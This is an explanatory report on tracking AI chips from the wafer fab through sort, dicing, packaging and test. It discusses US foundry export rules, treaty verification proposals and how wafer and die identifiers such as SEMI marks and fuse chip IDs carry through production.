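# Chain of custody for AI chips from the wafer fab through packaging and test

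## How a wafer becomes a finished AI chip, and where it changes hands

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. They begin as circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that holds dozens of copies of the same circuit, each called a die. Governments that agree to limit the computing power used for AI training need to know how many chips exist. People who design international agreements on AI have long seen the factory, or fab, as the place to count them, because only a few very expensive fabs can make the most advanced dies. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the number of facilities able to make chips suited to efficient training at fewer than two dozen worldwide.

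An inspector at the fab gate, where finished wafers leave the factory, can count wafers. Before a wafer's chips can compute anything, another company, often in a different country, usually has to cut the wafer into dies, join the dies to memory in a package and test the result. A wafer that disappears along the way holds a few dozen unfinished chips that another packager could finish. A fab that hides part of its output from inspectors also has to find a packager for the hidden wafers.

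Packagers and test houses give inspectors a second chance to check the fab's accounts. Each keeps its own record of what came in, what it used, what it scrapped and what went out, because it bills by the piece and must explain its losses to the customer. If those records disagree with the fab's, someone has made a mistake or is lying. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the goods at each stage. Whether it can close the gaps left at the fab gate depends first on what the later firms do to a wafer and what they count while doing it.

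### One Blackwell processor, step by step

NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre processor is a good example because its route is better documented than most. NVIDIA, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no fab. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the wafers in Taiwan and, since October 2025, near Phoenix, Arizona. Each processor combines two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. A successor, Rubin, has been entering production during 2026 and follows much the same order of work.

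After leaving the fab, wafers go through wafer sort, an electrical test of every die while the wafer is still whole. A machine lowers a card of fine needles onto the contacts of one die, powers it up, runs test patterns, stores the result and moves to the next. This produces a wafer map, a file with the position and test result of every die, which shows how many dies on each wafer are worth packaging. The foundry may do the sort itself or send the wafers to a specialist test house. Wafers sent out may come back through the same gate and later leave again, so an inspector who logs only departures would count them twice.

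Bumping covers the contacts with microscopic pillars of copper and solder, which will connect each die to the wiring beneath it. Plants bump the whole wafer at once, before or after sort depending on the product, so inventory is still counted in wafers at this stage. Ordinary chips are often bumped by an OSAT, an outsourced assembly and test company that packages dies made by others, but the foundry tends to do the bumping itself for a part like Blackwell.

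Dicing changes the unit to be tracked from the wafer to the individual die. The plant grinds the wafer thin from the back, mounts it on a sticky film and saws it apart. A machine then uses the wafer map to pick out the good dies, leaving the bad ones on the film. A rejected die may still be able to compute, because a large processor has many repeated cores and a die can miss the customer's specification when only a few of them fail. Good dies may go straight to assembly or sit for months in a die bank, a stock held for later packaging.

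TSMC assembles Blackwell with CoWoS-L, a variety of CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which is named for the order of assembly. Machines set the two compute dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them much faster than a circuit board could. The memory arrives as finished stacks, usually from abroad. SK hynix and Samsung make theirs in South Korea, and Micron makes its own in Taiwan and Japan. Interposers also come as wafers, each with room for perhaps fifteen Blackwell-sized assemblies, so an entry for "one wafer" in a packaging plant's log may refer to an interposer wafer that was never in the fab that made the compute dies. The plant cuts the interposer wafer apart and from then on counts modules, each with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks.

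Each module then goes onto a substrate, a small laminated board that spreads the interposer's fine contacts to the coarser spacing of a server's circuit board. Substrates come mostly from Japan and Taiwan. With a lid or stiffener on top, the module becomes a package, which is what most people mean by a chip. Mounting the module on the substrate is less demanding than the interposer work, and foundries have been more willing to outsource it to OSATs.

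In final test, a handler places each package in a socket, and a tester runs it at different temperatures and voltages and sorts the working packages into grades. In system-level test, which comes last, the package runs real software on a board much like the one in a server. This catches faults that the shorter electrical patterns miss. A specialist test house often does both tests. The item tracked at this stage is the package, and the tester can usually link it to the dies inside because each die carries an electronic chip ID, a number fixed in its circuitry.

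The count runs from wafers to dies to modules to packages, and each number can be worked out from the one before only if you know what the plant threw away. A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty this creates. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S), where the second term removes the partial dies at the edge. The largest die a standard lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which gives about 60 dies on a 300-millimetre wafer. For illustration, assume that a full carrier holds 25 such wafers, 70 per cent of dies pass wafer sort and about 95 per cent of packages pass final test.

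| Stage | What goes in | What goes on to the next stage | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab gate | – | 25 wafers | – |
| Wafer sort and dicing | 25 wafers with 1,500 dies | 1,050 good dies | 450 rejected dies |
| Interposer and substrate | 1,050 dies, 4,200 HBM stacks, 525 substrates | 525 packages | – |
| Final and system-level test | 525 packages | 500 finished chips | 25 failed packages, with 50 compute dies and 200 HBM stacks inside |

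The gate inspector records 25 wafers, and the test house records 500 processors. Both counts can be correct, but an inspector can confirm this only by also accounting for 450 rejected dies and 25 failed packages. If whoever runs the wafer sort overstates the reject rate by one percentage point, 15 good dies per carrier are recorded as rejects, enough for seven processors. Actual yields are also trade secrets and change as a process matures, so an outsider has no fixed figure to check a plant's reported yield against.

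### Whose hands, and in which country

A Blackwell processor changes hands less often than the number of production steps suggests, because TSMC both makes the compute dies and runs the CoWoS packaging lines. A wafer from one of its Taiwanese fabs can go to a packaging plant and come out as modules without leaving the company or Taiwan. The packaging plant's records are therefore a weaker check on the fab's records than another company's would be, since managers who wanted to hide wafers at the fab could tell the packaging plant to hide them too. The memory comes from separate companies, such as SK hynix, which have their own invoices for the eight stacks that each processor needs.

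There is less public evidence on who tests the product. In a 2026 post about its Taiwanese suppliers, NVIDIA listed TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC as key "wafer and chip partners" for Rubin, but did not say which steps each firm handles. Their lines of business indicate most of their roles. SPIL, part of the ASE group, is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company. KYEC (King Yuan Electronics) specializes in testing. Kinsus and UMTC (Unimicron) make substrates. In *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*, Wang (2026) described how these two and a third leading Taiwanese supplier were expanding to serve makers of graphics processors and other chips.

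NVIDIA has also agreed to pay KYEC in advance to build test capacity and reserve it exclusively for NVIDIA, including at KYEC's American subsidiary, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網's *輝達預付款鎖定測試產能 京元電擴大美國廠佈局*. It seems safe to infer that KYEC tests a large share of NVIDIA's AI chips, probably including Blackwell, though this rests on contracts and lines of business, not on any published routing. KYEC deducts its service fees from the advance, so there should be a running record of test charges that an inspector could compare with the number of chips tested.

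The split between in-house and outside work is also changing. In June 2026 DIGITIMES reported, in *Marvell、NVIDIA訂單在握 封測大廠日月光、京元電迎結構性成長*, that tight capacity in advanced packaging and test was leading foundries to pass overflow orders to OSATs. Work done at TSMC one quarter may be done at another company's plant the next. This gives inspectors records that are more independent, but also more sites to visit and more shipments to track.

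Wafers from TSMC's Taiwanese fabs need not cross a border before final test, although the memory packaged with them usually does, while wafers from its Arizona fabs always cross one. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's US plants send all of their output about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, because all of the company's CoWoS capacity is there. If an agreement put inspectors only in Phoenix, they could no longer track any Blackwell die made there once its wafer left for Taiwan. US export rules already treat the choice of packager as a point of control, through a list of approved firms.

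The US part of the chain is due to grow, mostly from 2028. Amkor, an OSAT, is building a packaging campus in Peoria, Arizona, and plans to start production there in early 2028. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and test services from Amkor. TSMC also plans its own CoWoS lines in Arizona before 2029. SK hynix is aiming for production in the second half of 2028 at an Indiana plant that will package HBM. NVIDIA signed a multi-year agreement with Amkor worth $1.5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). Hsiao's *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (2026) reports that the deal includes an advance payment for US capacity.

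In July, the board of the testing company KYEC approved up to $1.4 billion for a US plant. *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity* (Wang, 2026) described this as the company's largest overseas expansion. In November, KYEC's general manager said the plant, in Texas, was still on schedule (Wang, 2026, *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*). These deals are part of a wider round in which NVIDIA has reserved capacity through 2028 with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*).

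By about 2029, an Arizona wafer could become a tested chip without leaving the United States. Inspectors would need to ask fewer governments for access, but they would lose the customs declarations that each border crossing now produces. Those declarations are among the few records in the chain that neither the fab nor the packager keeps. Negotiators would also need to revise any list of sites drawn up in 2026 within three years.

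### What proposals for AI agreements say about tracking production

Papers on AI agreements often discuss tracking chips from the factory, but they usually give packaging and test only a sentence or two. Shavit wanted a directory of chip owners so that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips and be confident that no secret stockpile existed. He also wrote that wafers go from the fab to dicing and packaging plants, which are less concentrated than the fabs, so the parties need secure and verifiable transport at each step. Under his proposal, the most recent holder is responsible for any wafers or dies that go missing.

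*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four new institutions. It applies the same last-holder rule to state-of-the-art chips and adds random audits of a chip register, with physical inspections from fabs to data centres. It argues that random checks would probably catch anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run, because the run takes so many chips that they would have to steal on a large scale.

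The main appeal of the last-holder rule is that it gives every firm a reason to count carefully on receipt. But it works only where sender and receiver agree on how much changed hands, and the example of the 25-wafer carrier shows how far apart their counts could be. If the sender's map shows 1,050 good dies and the packager finds 1,030, either the packager has lost 20 dies or the map was wrong. Random audits have a different weakness at this stage. Drawing entries from a register and checking that the goods exist is a sound way to discover that a registered chip is missing. It cannot detect unregistered dies, and before final test most of the dies worth worrying about would be unregistered.

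Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, devote one line of a long list of mechanisms to chain of custody, in which firms document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. They also list having key producers register their facilities with a central verifier, and sending inspectors into fabs to check capacity, look for unauthorised production and audit inventories. They think new chips are comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them, and they mention only in a parenthesis that the chips "undergo further development" before reaching a data centre. They add that how well such tracking works would depend on the scope of the monitoring and on whether other ways of producing chips become viable.

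A draft agreement that Scher and other colleagues published in November 2025 is more specific about scope. Monitoring would begin with fabrication and cover logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop at any facility whose output the monitors could not track. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, since a chip's exterior reveals little about what it can do. They leave the monitoring methods and the final list of activities to monitor to an annex.

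In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, including those two. Six include some form of production tracking and three include fab inspections. Their own proposed regime builds on the November draft and would track every new AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They expect this to be technically sufficient today because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, three firms make HBM, and governments could halt production at a handful of sites if tracking failed. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

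Shavit thought the stage after the fab was less concentrated, while Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a bottleneck. Both can be right because they describe different work. Many plants can saw up a wafer and put a die in an ordinary package, but very few can join two maximum-size dies to eight HBM stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten's description fits Blackwell better in 2026, though it may not for long. Amkor's plant is on the way, and Intel is booked to package more than three million of Google's own AI processors in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also include testing among the steps to track, but their list of bottlenecks covers fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and lithography suppliers, not test houses. That omission is odd for a tracking scheme, because final test is where a company other than TSMC is most likely to count every finished package.

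None of these proposals explains how to calculate the number of packages from the number of wafers, or what to do with the rejects. Most of them deal mainly with what happens later, once a chip has an owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers register each high-performance chip at the point of manufacture, and its chain of custody follows finished chips from there. The chain from the wafer therefore ends where such registers begin, once a package has passed its last test. The smuggling of finished servers, prominent in the news of November and December 2026, happens after that point and can continue even when every wafer, die and package has a complete record.

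## Deciding which packagers and test houses may receive wafers

Inspectors can compare a fab's shipments with a packager's receipts only if they know which packager to visit. An agreement on chip production therefore has to settle first who may receive wafers and what each receiver must report. The declared channel is the set of sites, carriers and stores that the parties report and inspectors may check. Defining it also makes enforcement simpler, because keeping a wafer anywhere else is a breach, whatever the holder planned to do with it.

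Governments could approve packagers and test houses in advance and let fabs ship to them freely. They could instead require a licence for each shipment, or let fabs choose any receiver and report the shipment later.

### Approval, licences or later reports

Approval takes the most work at the start, because someone must check each firm's owners, customers and plants before the first wafer moves. Later shipments need no further permission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, adopted a list of this kind for China in 2007. That October, BIS (2007) named five companies with 14 facilities, and the goods that each could receive without its suppliers waiting for licences. The approvals had no expiry date. Such a list saves paperwork, but plants can change owners, take on new customers and send overflow work to subcontractors after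 they are vetted. The list also does not record how many wafers a plant receives, so a packager that secretly finishes extra wafers for a fab can stay on it until somebody compares the wafer counts.

Requiring a licence for each shipment involves the government before the goods leave and lets officials set conditions, including quantity limits. In January 2026 the United States began case-by-case review of sales of some AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires independent third-party testing. The text filed with the Federal Register also caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Unlike an approved list, such a cap requires someone to keep a running total of shipments.

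Licensing each shipment separately would cause delays and require more staff. A fab that shipped 20,000 wafers a month would fill 800 carriers of 25, so one licence per carrier would mean 9,600 decisions a year. BIS expected its entire 2025 rule on foundries to add 375 licence applications a year. In practice, officials would probably issue licences covering months of shipments, which would work much like an approved list with an expiry date.

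Letting fabs choose where to send wafers and report later burdens firms least, and it suits a market in which overflow packaging keeps moving between companies. But under the quarterly calendar that BIS uses for foundries, a sale on 1 May need not be reported until the end of August, and by then the packager could well have finished the chips and shipped them on. The packager may also be in a country that never agreed to admit inspectors, who could then do little even after learning where the wafers went.

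None of these designs detects a fab that makes undeclared wafers. Such a fab does not apply for a licence for them or report them, and it can send them to a listed packager as easily as to an unlisted one. A list still helps because it limits the number of plants where inspectors have to count.

### The presumption in the US foundry rule

The closest thing to a working model is the American foundry due diligence rule, an export control that combines all three designs. The United States approves some designers and packagers, requires licences for shipments that do not qualify, and collects quarterly reports on an intermediate group of designers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) created the rule after Huawei had obtained AI dies from TSMC through another Chinese designer, Sophgo. The rule applies to foreign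 foundries because they make advanced chips with American tools and software.

BIS was worried that a foundry may not know what products its dies will end up in. A customer could order dies just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hire an OSAT to combine them in a package that exceeds the legal limit. BIS had earlier told foundries to be wary of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. Design files were not much help, since contracts may bar a foundry from studying them and a chip's performance is hard to judge from them.

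So BIS reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export certain logic chips, or transfer them to another firm in the same country, the regulation creates "a presumption that the item is 3A090.a and designed or marketed for datacenters". Entry 3A090.a on the US control list covers the most powerful AI chips. The presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" (a manufacturing generation from the mid-2010s) or below, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. This includes phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. A company that cannot overcome the presumption must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and get a licence wherever one is required.

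Whether a chip really belongs under 3A090.a depends on its speed. BIS defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. A chip capable of 300 trillion floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers performs 150 trillion such steps, which gives a TPP of 4,800. The entry covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers those with at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the area of advanced logic in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more.

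A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in three ways. A customer's assurance is not enough unless it comes through one of them.

| Way to overcome the presumption | Who attests | What they attest |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised company designed the chip | The designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds |
| The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | The foundry | The finished package is below the transistor limit |
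| An approved OSAT packages the die | The OSAT | The finished package is below the transistor limit |

The base limit is 30 billion transistors per package. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The regulation has no separate figure for 2028. One of its paragraphs also mistakenly has companies presume control when the count "is below 30 billion", where BIS's explanation has "exceeding".

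A company estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. If the process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 20 billion transistors and passes, but two such dies in one package count as 40 billion and fail. The foundry can't tell from the wafer how many dies will go into each package, so BIS wants the packager to confirm the count.

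This method can overstate the true count considerably, so a result below the limit is safe to rely on. It needs only the process name, the die area and the number of dies in a package, and a treaty inspector could check all three without learning much about how the chip works. In borderline cases, companies may instead run design-checking software on the design file.

### Who is on the lists, and who reports

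The rule named 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Apple. It gave a second, temporary status of "authorised" to designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in two groups of countries the US trusts on export controls (Country Groups A:1 and A:5). These designers could not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent there. They also had to agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry would pass to BIS. Under the January 2025 text, a designer seeking this status after 13 April 2026 must also have applied for full approval, and it loses the status 180 days after applying.

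BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) listed 24 approved OSATs in June 2025, and press reports still put the number at 24 in November 2026. The list includes specialist packagers such as Amkor and ASE, as well as companies that run fabs, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. BIS drew up the original list itself by identifying packagers and test houses already working on advanced logic chips and vetting them with public and government information.

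A company that wants to be listed must describe its owners and business, give the address of every site, list the advanced chips it expects to handle and explain how it keeps records. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of several agencies weighs the company's export control record, its ability to prevent diversion and its home country's export controls, and can later suspend or revoke the listing. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot be listed, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

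Only foundries report regularly, and only about authorised designers. Each quarter the foundry sends BIS the designer's name and address, and the type and quantity of products the designer bought that are controlled or presumed to be controlled. It attaches a vetting form with 21 questions. Some concern the designer's identity, such as whether it lacks a website or has a phone number from another country. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is out of line with the size of the company, or whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead.

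BIS estimated that the new requests and reports would mean 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. The time is short because the rule requires little. A packager that had to account for every wafer, die and reject would need far longer.

### Two years of uncertain enforcement

A presumption that a chip is controlled matters only if exporting a controlled chip requires a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from a different regulation of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule as first published also had an error in its licence table, which BIS (2025) corrected that February in a notice of the same title. The notice confirmed that chips presumed to be controlled needed a licence for any destination. Three months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

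Members of Congress disagreed about what this did to the foundry rule. Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS on 17 July 2026 that the announcement had removed the requirement that made the rule effective, and that foundries could again make and export advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote on 6 August that the position was ambiguous and urged BIS to confirm that the rule remained in force. He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect.

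Warren asked for the licence records, the foundries' quarterly reports and the vetting forms since May 2025. Moolenaar asked whether BIS had found any diversion by firms that ignored the rule. Neither letter includes an example of such diversion. The evidence that foundries complied is therefore one committee's understanding, and testing it would require the documents Warren requested.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left doubt about sales of finished chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) took this as a sign that American firms may have been making such sales for more than a year. Those chips had already passed final test, so the case does not directly concern packagers,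 but it shows how quickly exporters can come to doubt a legal duty when the regulation behind it is in question.

### The amendment of 19 November 2026

BIS changed the foundry rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a larger regulation mostly about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The regulation formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Licence requirements for advanced AI chips now depend mainly on the destination, the owner and the use. The regulation adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are made.

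The amendment closes two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for designers in all the listed countries. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times, a foundry can no longer rely on its own packaging or on an approved OSAT's attestation if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the five countries or in three US-defined groups of countries of concern (D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia). The foundry can now overcome the presumption only if the designer has approved or authorised status. A designer with a Chinese parent cannot obtain either status, so the foundry needs a licence to ship the designer's chips.

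BIS's stated reason is that the US government needs oversight of companies in certain countries that seek to use advanced chip plants in third countries. This describes the scheme officials wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in South-East Asia, split a design so that each chip stays below the transistor limit, and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. Even if an OSAT truthfully attested that each package held fewer than 30 billion transistors, the buyer could still use many of those packages together. The amendment addresses this by requiring stricter checks on the designer, but it does not require packagers to provide any more information about what they handle.

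Part of the industry expects to lose business. 이 reports concern for Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers, because smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the two closed routes. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. A small Singaporean designer with an ordinary networking chip now has to get approval in Washington or have its foundry apply for a licence, even if a trusted packager could confirm in minutes that the chip is harmless. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that parts of the wider regulation were unexpected and would have major consequences for many industries. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American trade body, sent BIS comments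 and questions about the original foundry provisions in March 2025.

Moolenaar had suggested that BIS rescind the Diffusion Rule and, at the same time, create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and OSATs. BIS's summary of the amendment describes a narrower change, which leaves designers in places that already face a licence requirement with fewer ways around the presumption. The amendment ends the argument over the Diffusion Rule, and it makes the designer's location matter more than before and the choice of packager matter less.

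### What a treaty could take from the rule

The tests in the foundry rule concern what a die will become and who ordered it, and the rule does not require anyone to match wafer or die counts. The only quantity foundries must report regularly is the number of controlled chips they sold to each authorised designer in a quarter. Packagers do not have to report how many wafers they received or how many dies they packaged or scrapped, so there is no packager's figure to compare with the foundry's. Foundries need not report sales to approved designers, so the reports can entirely omit NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, which would be the most important ones to count under any agreement on AI. BIS has reserved the right to impose reporting on approved OSATs and designers that cause concern.

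An attestation about transistors cannot fill this gap because it describes a product without giving its quantity. For example, an approved OSAT might receive a carrier with 1,050 good dies of 20 billion transistors each, ordered for single-die packages. It packages 500 of them and correctly attests that each package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If a manager then sells the other 550 dies to someone who joins them in pairs, the attestation is still true of the 500. The sale would break the rule, since the OSAT has no valid ground for shipping loose dies, but no report required by the rule would reveal it to BIS.

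A packager does not have to be on the list of approved OSATs to receive AI dies. The list matters when a foundry needs a packager to confirm that an unfamiliar designer's chip is below the limit. Blackwell needs no such confirmation, because everyone agrees that it is a controlled chip and NVIDIA is an approved designer. For such chips, BIS offered a standing license exemption called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which the November amendment keeps. As the January 2025 rule describes it, a foundry may use the exemption to send the dies for production or storage to any private company whose location, headquarters and ultimate parent are all outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. KYEC, which probably tests a large share of NVIDIA's AI chips, is not among the 24 approved OSATs. The rule is therefore strictest about the packager when a chip is supposed to be below the limit, whereas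 an agreement to limit AI chips would need to be strictest when the chip is known to be an AI chip.

Some parts would carry over well. Presuming that every advanced logic wafer contains AI dies until someone shows otherwise leaves the proof to the firms that have the information, and the foundry can confirm the manufacturing process at once. The transistor estimate then gives makers of phone and laptop chips an easy way to rebut the presumption, at least for smaller designs. An agreement that limits total computing power should still count the packages cleared by that estimate, since enough small chips can match the computing power of a large one. Consent to on-site reviews is also worth copying, and should be required of every listed firm from the first day.

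A treaty would also need to change other parts of the American rule. The approved OSAT list names companies, but inspectors visit plants, and Amkor and ASE each run plants in several countries. The 2007 list for China was better in this respect because it tied each approval to particular facilities and goods. Test houses need separate entries, because a wafer may go to one for sorting before it reaches a packager, and the American rule accepts an attestation only from the firm that does the packaging. If China is a party, the treaty cannot exclude every company with a Chinese parent, and JCET, one of the world's largest OSATs, is Chinese. The parties would have to approve plants jointly and accept inspections of their own plants, and one government's refusal could keep a plant off the list.

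A treaty on AI chips would probably do best to list approved plants, require prompt reports from both the sender and the receiver of every shipment, and require individual licences only for shipments to plants not on the list. Letting companies send wafers to any plant they choose would fail because inspectors need a right of entry before the wafers arrive. If sender and receiver both report within days, licensing every shipment would add much work and little information. Each plant would have to report the wafers or dies it received, the packages it made or tested, its rejects and its remaining stock, and name any subcontractor before sending work out. The treaty itself should contain these duties. The American rule's licence requirement was in another regulation, which left foundries and Congress unsure for more than a year whether the rule still applied.

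## Giving each wafer and die an identity that survives packaging

When a fab reports shipping a wafer and a packager reports scrapping one, an inspector has to know whether it was the same wafer. Production removes or hides the identifiers that would show this: grinding removes the mark on the back of the wafer, sawing separates each die from the position that identified it, and the package covers the die. At every step, someone has to record which new label corresponds to which old one. If one record is missing, only a number stored inside the die can link the finished chip to its wafer.

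### From a mark on the wafer to a number in the die

The company that makes the blank silicon wafer applies the first label, a patch of tiny dots on the back, usually burned in with a laser. SEMI, the chip industry's main standards body, set the format in its T7 standard (SEMI 1997). The patch measures 1 by 4 millimetres and holds an eight-character wafer number, a two-character supplier code and two check characters, according to Barcodesoft, which sells software for making it. Because the wafer supplier assigns the number, inspectors get one identifier that the fab did not choose.

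The fab then groups its wafers into lots, typically of 25, and its software records what happens to each lot. The record also links the supplier's number for each wafer to the fab's own name for it, such as "lot N7K2Q, wafer 14". When a plant grinds the wafer thin, it removes the supplier's mark, and only the fab's name is left.

Wafer sort adds the wafer map, which identifies each die by column and row. SEMI (2005) defined a common format for these maps in its E142 standard. The standard also covers the frames, strips and trays that later hold dies and packages, so a packager can record a die's move from one to another. Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map*, part of a guide to factory software, lists separate maps for test results, device IDs and transfers.

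Once a machine has picked a die off the film, its position on the wafer is no longer visible. Large digital chips therefore carry an electronic chip ID, which the tester usually burns into one-time fuses during wafer sort. The ID typically contains the lot, wafer, die position and test program version, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. The tester can add more bits after packaging.

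NVIDIA's older Tegra mobile processors show how little space this takes. The open-source start-up program U-Boot includes code that reads their fuses and assembles a 64-bit ID:

4 (chip type) + 4 (vendor) + 6 (fab) + 26 (lot) + 6 (wafer) + 9 (column) + 9 (row) = 64 bits.

A lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter, so there are 36⁵, or about 60.5 million, possible codes. They all fit in the 26 bits, which can hold 67.1 million values. Lot N7K2Q, for instance, becomes the number 38,983,778. NVIDIA may arrange the bits differently in Blackwell, but anyone who can read and decode an ID of this kind can tell which wafer the die came from, even if the packager has lost its records.

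The table follows one invented die from blank wafer to final test. All the numbers are made up, and the layout is simplified.

| Stage | What identifies the object | What the firm records |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | Dots on the back: A4T7Q0M2 | Wafer A4T7Q0M2 arrived from the supplier |
| Fab | The same dots | A4T7Q0M2 is wafer 14 of lot N7K2Q |
| Wafer sort: map | Position on the wafer | Wafer 14, column 5, row 3: passed |
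| Wafer sort: chip ID | Fuses: N7K2Q / 14 / 5 / 3 | The tester wrote the ID and read it back |
| Assembly | Fuses, now inside a module | Dies 14/5/3 and 14/6/3 went into module M0831 with eight listed HBM stacks |
| Package marking | Code on the lid: P55102 | Module M0831 became package P55102 |
| Final test | Lid code and fuses | P55102 contains dies 14/5/3 and 14/6/3: passed, top grade |

The last row matters most to an inspector because the tester can read the compute dies' IDs through the socket and compare them with the packager's list. A substituted die would show up as a mismatch.

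### Keeping track through assembly

Packagers have been slower than fabs to keep records for each die. E142 requires little more than the die's position on the wafer, its place in the package and a compatible file that links the two. Even so, Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that tight profit margins made OSATs reluctant to adopt it. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions told the publication that customers now demand compliance and that companies without it are losing business. His company sells systems for keeping these records, so he has an interest in saying this, but customers who buy costly multi-die packages do have good reason to want them.

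Die positions can also cause errors. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) explains that wafer-test machines often number rows and columns in their own way, while assembly machines use only E142 coordinates. On a wafer with nine rows, row 3 counted from the bottom is row 7 counted from the top. A packager that confused the two systems would pick the wrong dies or link the right dies to the wrong history. SEMI's working group proposed a standard way to convert between the systems and planned to put it to a vote in August and September 2026. Until firms adopt such a standard, an inspector who finds a mismatch should check the coordinates before suspecting theft.

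Two more SEMI standards extend identification beyond assembly. T19 covers identification marks on individual devices, from bare dies to finished packages. T23 (SEMI, 2019) sets minimum requirements for a device ID that firms can follow from manufacture to the final system, including for packages with several chips. It allows both electronic IDs and two-dimensional codes on the package.

Cheaper products may have neither. *Device Test Traceability* (2025), by engineers at the chipmaker Ampleon, describes products without barcodes whose numbers operators had to type in one by one at final test, which was practical only for small batches. Automated testing needed unbroken number sequences, since a skipped number could make the tester assign the wrong serials. An AI processor is valuable enough to justify a code on every package, but a treaty that also covered smaller chips would run into this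 problem.

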